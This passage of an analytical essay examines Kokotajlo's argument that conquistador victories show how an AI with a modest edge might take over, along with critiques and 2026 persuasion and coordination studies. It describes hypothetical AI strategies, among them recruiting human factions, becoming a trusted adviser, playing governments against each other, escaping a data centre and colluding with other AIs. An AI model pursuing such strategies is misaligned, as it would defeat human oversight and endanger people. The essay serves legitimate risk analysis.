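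The claim about resources is the easiest to accept. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Spain and Portugal also committed far less than their full strength to these wars. He therefore treats the expeditions as something close to private groups conquering states.

The claim that the conquistadors had a modest edge is more contentious. Kokotajlo points out that armoured men still died, that gunpowder ran short, and that Albuquerque sometimes faced enemies with more cannon than he had. In June 2020 he gave a short talk on the subject, which he published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. When a listener suggested that armour had made the Spaniards almost impossible to hurt, he replied that many of them had swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He added that they were nearly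 wiped out several times.

### Technology and cunning

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to technology and cunning. To show that technology was not enough, he asks readers to suppose that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left. They would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have taken over Mexico. The Spaniards must therefore have had something besides their equipment. He doesn't think it was just a run of brilliant commanders, because one small region was unlikely to produce so many at once.

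Kokotajlo's "non-expert guess" is that the conquistadors were better at strategy and diplomacy. They knew when they could get away with breaking their word, which outrages local people would tolerate, and how to talk them into an alliance. Their opponents often misjudged them. Kokotajlo attributes this to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same advantage.

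The thought experiment takes away more than the Spaniards' experience. Five hundred local warriors would have come from one of the region's rival peoples, while Cortés was an outsider to them all, and the warriors would have had no ships bringing more horses and powder. Kokotajlo himself says that Cortés and Pizarro may have got a hearing only because they claimed to represent a large state. If the 500 warriors would have failed, any of these differences could be the reason.

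Kokotajlo also says that if he is wrong about cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because the conquistadors would have won with an even smaller advantage. That follows only if no other advantage compensated for the lack of cunning. If they needed a fleet that could keep bringing reinforcements, an AI would need some equivalent.

### How a small force grows

In his talk, Kokotajlo explains how a modest advantage could lead to such a large conquest. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A newcomer does this partly by defeating rivals in battle and partly by offering a better *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. Someone who expects all his neighbours to obey the newcomer has a reason to obey too, even if he dislikes the newcomer. Each victory brings allies for the next battle,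 so the newcomer doesn't have to defeat everyone at once.

As an invented example, suppose a band of 500 can beat forces up to twice its size, and half of each beaten force then joins it. If it always fights the largest force it can beat and we ignore casualties, it doubles with every victory and reaches 128,000 after eight, even though it can still beat only forces up to twice its size. If nobody joins, it stays at 500 and can never beat an army of more than 1,000. Much therefore depends on whether the losers change sides and whether the band can fight its rivals one at a time.

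A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk compared conquest to wealth. The richest people have tens of billions of dollars, but they are not a million times cleverer or luckier than average. They were good enough to stay in charge of a business that could keep growing, so how rich they became depended largely on the size of the world economy. The commenter predicted that in a world 1,000 times bigger, they would be roughly 1,000 times richer. Likewise, once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage was.

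Conquerors elsewhere have also relied on people changing sides. In Bengal in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company won the Battle of Plassey after the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, defected with much of the army. The victory led to the Company gaining the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and the revenue helped pay for its further expansion.

The process has limits, since nobody has conquered the whole world. Participants in the talk's discussion suggested that distance and language make large empires hard to run, and that groups lose cohesion once their enemies are weak and far away. One estimated that premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire grew well beyond that but soon split in a war of succession. An AI that could send messages instantly and run many copies of itself might not face the same limits, although its copies would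 still have to stay loyal to one another.

### Advisers who become rulers

In his 2020 post, Kokotajlo uses this model to imagine AI takeover as a conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The group with AI advisers wins, but by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't. The AI corresponds to Cortés, and its human followers to the Tlaxcalans.

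An AI in this position might not need any new physical technology. Kokotajlo thinks it could be enough to have better software for tasks such as flying drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and producing propaganda. The AI wouldn't need unlimited powers of persuasion, and it might need to be only somewhat better than other AI systems that humans still controlled. It also wouldn't have to know much at first. Cortés learned about Mexico as he went, and an AI that escaped its training environment knowing only a few general facts about its creators could do the same if it learned quickly.

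Kokotajlo has more difficulty with disunity. He asks why the conquistadors managed to play local groups off against one another, when a local ruler could have done the same to the conquistadors. His answer is partly cunning but "mostly other things", and he presumes that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered. He expects AI systems to coordinate well too, even while competing fiercely. But presuming unity restates the puzzle more than it explains it, and the idea that humans could not exploit quarrels between AI systems depends on that presumption.

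Kokotajlo and several colleagues told a similar story in much more detail in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The version posted on the forum LessWrong links to his 2020 post. In one of the scenario's two endings, an AI called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials within a few months. It gives them excellent advice, trades favours and mostly follows the rules, because humans could still switch it off if it attempted an open coup. *AI 2027* does not assume that Agent-5 has unlimited powers of persuasion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

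The AI systems in *AI 2027* also benefit from human rivalry. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about America. Each government gives its AI more control over weapons and factories. The AI systems then negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them with a shared successor, which secretly serves their goals instead of the humans'. The conquistadors cooperated less well, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves.

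In the scenario, though, a modest advantage explains only how humans come to rely on the AI. By the time it kills them with biological weapons in 2030, it is far more intelligent than any human and has an enormous robot economy. The Manchu conquest of China is perhaps a closer precedent than anything the Spaniards did. In 1644, the Ming general Wu Sangui let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him fight the rebels who had captured Beijing. The Manchus drove out the rebels, then put their own emperor on the throne.

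### A modest edge or an incomprehensible opponent

Writers on AI use the conquests to support two claims, which they often conflate. The first is that a modest edge was enough to win, so an AI might take over without being vastly more capable than humans. The second is that the weaker side could not understand what it faced, so humans should not expect to foresee how an AI would defeat them. The first claim implies that AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of ability. The second doesn't bear on that level, but it gives people less reason to feel safe just because they cannot think of a way for an AI to win.

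Kokotajlo mainly considers a modest advantage, but Leopold Aschenbrenner applies the same cases to a much larger one in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He cites all three conquests to argue that whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could quite possibly overthrow the US government. Like Kokotajlo, he says the conquistadors won through better technology and cunning, without god-like power.

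But Aschenbrenner expects billions of AI systems that think orders of magnitude faster than humans and do a century's worth of research within years. He compares the resulting military advantage to a 21st-century army fighting "a 19th century brigade of horses and bayonets". If a modest edge was enough for Cortés, an enormous one should be too, so the conquests support Aschenbrenner's conclusion but add little to it. He also expects weapons that people "can't yet fathom", which is a form of the argument from incomprehension. The conqueror in his example could also be a human who controls the AI, and the AI would then correspond to the steel and horses rather than to Cortés.

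Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of AI, argue more directly from the weaker side's incomprehension in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they guess that a superintelligence would attack with strange technology that humans had not thought possible. They say this is what usually happens when groups with different levels of technology meet, and compare it to "the Aztecs facing down guns". Transformer's *Book Review* also quotes that line.

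The example is weaker than it seems, because guns did little to win the war in Mexico. The Mexica soon understood Spanish weapons well enough to adapt to them, but had no time to make similar ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim closer to Kokotajlo's. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a fictional story in the book suggests that even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without breaks. No conquistador had these advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human, although nobody can predict its moves. A human player loses despite knowing the rules, so an opponent can be unpredictable without using technology that seems impossible.

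Cajamarca may have been a surprise of that kind. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk read Diamond as saying that the Spaniards won largely by doing things outside the native frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to a meeting and then kidnapping him. Another replied that the Incas understood deception well. This commenter also doubted that writing, one of Diamond's proximate causes, was decisive, because Pizarro was illiterate, and thought the Spaniards' greater experience of first contact with other peoples was a more likely explanation.

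If so, Pizarro caught Atahualpa with a trick that Atahualpa could have understood, and surprise briefly made a modest advantage more effective. Later events in Peru suggest that the Spaniards did not need the surprise to last. By 1536 Manco Inca had lived among them and knew how they behaved. Kokotajlo notes that Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, yet he still could not retake Cuzco.

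Diamond's explanation makes it harder to argue that a modest edge was enough, because the advantages he cites belonged to whole societies, not small bands. Kokotajlo describes the Aztecs and Spaniards as "pretty similar" on paper, since both were medieval, feudal civilisations. In Diamond's account, the Spaniards were few but had much better technology.

An AI trained on human writing would inherit much of the same knowledge as the people it faced, so it would need another source for a lead of that size. Aschenbrenner expects automated research to open, in a few years, the sort of gap that took millennia to develop between continents. Kokotajlo's claim that a smaller lead could be enough relies most on the example of Albuquerque, who took ports, but not empires, from enemies with comparable weapons.

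## Whether the precedent holds for AI

Some of Kokotajlo's critics thought he had the history wrong. Others accepted the history but doubted that people could learn much about software from it. The longest argument was about disease and took place in the comments on his 2020 post.

### Disease and the arithmetic of collapse

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, argued that epidemics destroyed the American societies and that Spanish technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He compared the Americas with Africa, where he said many societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. Europeans still could not conquer them until the late 19th century, he argued, because Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. The comparison is shaky, since much of sub-Saharan Africa had iron weapons, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked. Kokotajlo replied that if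 tropical disease kept Europeans out of Africa, this helped his own case, because failure there for ordinary military reasons would have made their American victories look more like flukes.

He also pointed out that Albuquerque had won without any help from disease, and that even a terrible epidemic would have left the Spaniards hopelessly outnumbered. If a force is outnumbered 10,000 to 1 and disease kills nine in ten of its opponents, it is still outnumbered 1,000 to 1, and its victory is almost as surprising. Barnett thought that a society which loses nine in ten of its people stops functioning because its chain of command is gone. He agreed that it was fair to summarize his view, as another reader had, as a loss of at least 99.9 per cent of the society's effective strength. On that assumption the force is effectively outnumbered only 10 to 1, and good weapons might be enough to overcome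 that.

Both men initially assumed too high a death toll. Kokotajlo later noted that the early epidemics killed closer to half the population, which would make the odds 1 to 5,000. To bring those odds to 1 to 10, disorder would have to reduce the survivors' effectiveness 500-fold. The Mexica were not that ineffective, since they defended Tenochtitlan for more than two months after the smallpox epidemic. Kokotajlo also predicted, without having checked, that the Black Death had not let small bands of outsiders take over European states, although it killed a comparable share of the population.

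The calculation leaves out the allies, who made up nearly all of Cortés's army and also caught smallpox. So disease mattered most if it changed whom people were willing to follow, and Kokotajlo came to see whether it did as the crux. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés in 1519, before the epidemic, which supports Kokotajlo's view. Barnett can point to the towns that let Cortés choose their new lords after the epidemic.

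Kokotajlo then published predictions about what he would conclude from William Prescott's 19th-century histories of the two conquests, read the histories, and scored his predictions.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, possibly more than 50% |
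| The book would show disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Pizarro's strategy drew on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |
| The Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

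The exercise made it harder for him to fit the history to his theory, but he judged the results himself, and one reader complained that the criteria were vague. His verdict on Cortés's chances relies on the account that Cortés ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, which Townsend doubts. On the third prediction, he admitted that he might have forgotten to look for evidence. The "unclear" result is a problem for his argument because cunning is half of his explanation for the conquests. He found better support in the conquest of Peru, since Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand and Atahualpa had never heard of him.

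While arguing with Barnett, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post that limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading what he called three giant history books. The caveat was worth keeping, even though he was probably right that disease did not decide the Mexican war by itself, because Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war and Cortés found cities that had wanted to bring down Tenochtitlan for decades. Kokotajlo argued that civil wars and rebellions are common enough for an AI to find one. Barnett answered that a world already in disarray is a big assumption, and that whatever caused the disarray would then deserve more attention than the AI.

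The two did agree that an AI might cause an epidemic. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts the book's story of an AI called Sable that does this. An AI could choose the disease and when to release it, whereas Cortés did not plan the smallpox epidemic. This is a reason to worry about engineered pandemics, but it has little to do with the conquistadors' skill.

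### How large the edge was

Another reader pointed Kokotajlo to Devereaux's view that Native American military technology was thousands of years behind the Old World's. If Spanish arms were that far ahead, the conquistadors' victories do not show that a modest technological advantage is enough for conquest.

Kokotajlo replied to a similar critic that he meant an edge that looks modest on paper. From a list of the conquistadors' assets and their enemies' technology, he would have guessed that they could take on a force ten times their size. He imagines someone arguing that an AI in charge of North Korea would have better drones and rockets for a few years, but that America and China would still crush it. He thinks that person may be underrating better drones, just as he would have underrated horses and steel. One of his examples is a camera-equipped rifle that fires only when it calculates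 that the bullet will hit. A soldier could hold it out from behind cover without exposing his head, and building it would require no new science.

The point that people misjudge how much an advantage is worth is sensible, but it is a different claim from saying that a small advantage is enough. People can overestimate an advantage as well as underestimate it. For twenty years the United States had far better equipment than the Taliban, and the Taliban still took back Afghanistan.

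Kokotajlo's reading also suggests that Cortés could not have relied on weapons alone. Before first reaching Tenochtitlan, Cortés had won seven pitched battles against forces 5 to 50 times larger than his own. Yet Kokotajlo thinks a single city-state could have wiped the Spaniards out by attacking for several days without a break, so Cortés needed diplomacy to survive long enough to meet the Aztecs. An AI with a smaller technical lead would depend even more on finding people to fight for it.

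### What an AI could offer its allies

The native states used the Spaniards for their own ends, so an AI would presumably need to offer human factions something they already wanted. This would be easy to find, since governments want an advantage over rival governments and companies want one over their competitors. A faction could work with the AI without trusting it or sharing its aims, just as Tlaxcala did not share the aims of the Spanish crown.

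Cortés and Pizarro also gained by claiming that a large state backed them, and Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could make a similar claim. It could tell people that every later AI would give the same advice, so they would have to either reach an agreement with this one or do without AI.

It is harder to explain why the outsiders ended up in charge. The Tlaxcalans had an excellent chance to get rid of them in July 1520, when Cortés's beaten and wounded men took refuge in Tlaxcala. The Mexica sent envoys to propose an alliance against the Spaniards, and some Tlaxcalan leaders favoured it. The others decided that Tenochtitlan was the greater danger and expected the Spaniards to rule as lightly as earlier conquerors had.

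In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant noted that the Spaniards at first did not speak the local languages, worked through native nobles, and reused the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. More direct control took much longer. Meanwhile, more Spaniards arrived and the native population shrank. Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is when people lose their last realistic chance to expel an invader, even if the worst harm comes decades later. He calls the time before that date the window of opportunity.

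An AI would not have the fleets that reinforced the Spanish, or an epidemic to weaken its allies unless it created one. It might instead gain power as its users came to depend on it and let their own skills and institutions lapse. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, though, those users could at first switch off their ally without fighting it, as long as they controlled the computers it ran on.

### The expeditions that failed

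Kokotajlo also responded in 2020 to the charge that he had picked convenient cases, writing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that both fell. When a listener at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. In another discussion, he guessed that one or two expeditions of similar size had failed for every one that succeeded.

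Some of the failed expeditions had much the same advantages as those of Cortés and Pizarro. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida. Only four of them reached Mexico, in 1536. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with some 600 men and more than 200 horses. He took chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had taken Atahualpa, but no single chief controlled the region. He died by the Mississippi in 1542, and only about half his men survived the expedition.

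Hernando de Soto had seen the conquest of Peru succeed, but his experience and steel weapons were not enough in Florida. Kokotajlo can fairly reply that Florida had no empire to conquer. But that means the successes depended on finding a state with a capital to take and officials who would keep collecting tribute for a new ruler. In this respect the modern world is more like Mexico than Florida, although it has many capitals rather than one.

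The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor either. In 1553 they killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Their leader, Lautaro, had learned how the Spaniards fought while he was Valdivia's servant. The Mapuche took up riding, and in a rising that began in 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of the towns south of the Biobío River. They kept their independence until the 1880s. The Portuguese met a strong, well-armed state in China. In 1521, ten years after Albuquerque took Malacca, a Ming fleet drove them from Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong. They later settled at Macau because Chinese officials let them.

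By Kokotajlo's higher count, two expeditions in the Americas succeeded and between six and twelve failed, a success rate of between one in four and one in seven. This rate is a poor guide to what any one AI would achieve, since the expeditions failed in many different ways. But even a low rate need not be reassuring if there are many attempts. If each attempt had a one in seven chance of success, and nobody learned from the earlier ones, five attempts would be more likely than not to include a success.

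Whether the defenders learn therefore matters, and Kokotajlo's own example is Japan. When the American commander Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to force the country to trade, Kokotajlo thinks the technological gap was at least as large as in Mexico. But the Japanese had followed events abroad through the Dutch and Chinese traders at Nagasaki, and the Dutch had warned them that Perry was coming. Kokotajlo correctly predicted, before checking, that Japan's ruler would have stayed well away from Perry, unlike Moctezuma and Atahualpa with the conquistadors.

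He concedes that Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more. He is wrong to say that Japan modernised without a change of regime, because the shogun's government fell within fifteen years. Still, no foreigner replaced it. The example suggests that people who know what is coming can survive a large gap if they have time to close it. People today have had more warning about AI than the Aztecs had about Spain.

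Kokotajlo compares conquest to wealth to explain why no conqueror has taken the whole world. Having money makes it easier to get more, but nobody has ever owned all of it. The comparison explains how an empire can grow and still stop, but gives no reason to expect an AI to go further. Cortés and Albuquerque also had a safe country outside the war, which a would-be conqueror of the whole world would lack.

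### Software on other people's computers

An AI has some advantages over an expedition and some disadvantages. Cortés had to feed his 500 men and could not double their number without a ship from Cuba. An AI needs no food and can copy itself onto any suitable computer, but it depends on chips and electricity, which humans own. It would also begin inside a company's data centre, where its opponents could read much of what it wrote.

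Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the obstacles Sable gets past in the story are also opportunities to stop it. Companies could guard a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to prevent it from smuggling out a copy of itself. Laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap, fast language models could check a more capable system's memory and emails for signs of a plot.

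The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning, and they split intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also expect the economic and social effects to come slowly, because adopting a technology takes longer than inventing it, as the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes.

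The conquistadors' history partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They are right that capability and power are separate, but capability can turn into power within two years. Cortés landed with some capability and very little power, and he gained power from people who thought he was useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on humans staying in control, as the Tlaxcalans expected to do when they allied with Cortés.

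An AI might also decide not to attempt a takeover. Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that many arguments for expecting AI takeover assume a system so capable that it could win easily and in many ways. A less capable system would have to consider what would happen if it failed and what it could get by cooperating instead. Cortés had unusually little to lose, because he had defied the governor of Cuba and risked arrest if he turned back. An AI with only a modest advantage might have a better alternative than he did.

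The other large difference is that the defenders also have AI. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to steer those agents, which could collude and exclude people. Kraus answers that developers might not have to align AI systems perfectly to prevent widespread collusion. If the defending systems are loyal, the superintelligence is in the position of the Portuguese at Tunmen. Otherwise, humans are worse off than the Mexica, because they don't know which forces are on their side.

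### What experiments in 2026 add

An AI that has to recruit allies must be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

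The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and people mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Producing many claims is a different skill from the cunning Kokotajlo credits to Cortés, who had to work out what a Tlaxcalan lord wanted and when to stop pushing. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later.

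Hidden persuasion was much less effective in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot argued covertly against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this chatbot had moved opinion by about 1 point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

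Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and finds no evidence that the large persuasive effects measured in studies have carried over to the wider world. This counts against the idea that AI systems can already persuade the public of anything, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. It is weaker evidence against an AI gaining influence as a trusted adviser, as the one in *AI 2027* does by giving officials good advice for months. None of these experiments tested whether people hand over decisions to a system whose advice keeps proving right.

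Kokotajlo also assumes that AI systems will coordinate well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to miss almost no cases, but it also had a cost target that made this impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in the team kept to their own part of the job and often ignored or explained away a danger they would have dealt with if working alone.

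So copies of one model do not automatically act as a single agent. That would handicap an AI conspiracy, but also a team of AI systems guarding against one. A simple remedy, putting one agent in charge of safety and circulating a written specification, brought the teams studied by Srinivasan and colleagues back to the standard of a single agent. But they studied cooperative agents with no hidden aims, so their results cannot show how well AI systems would coordinate in a plot.
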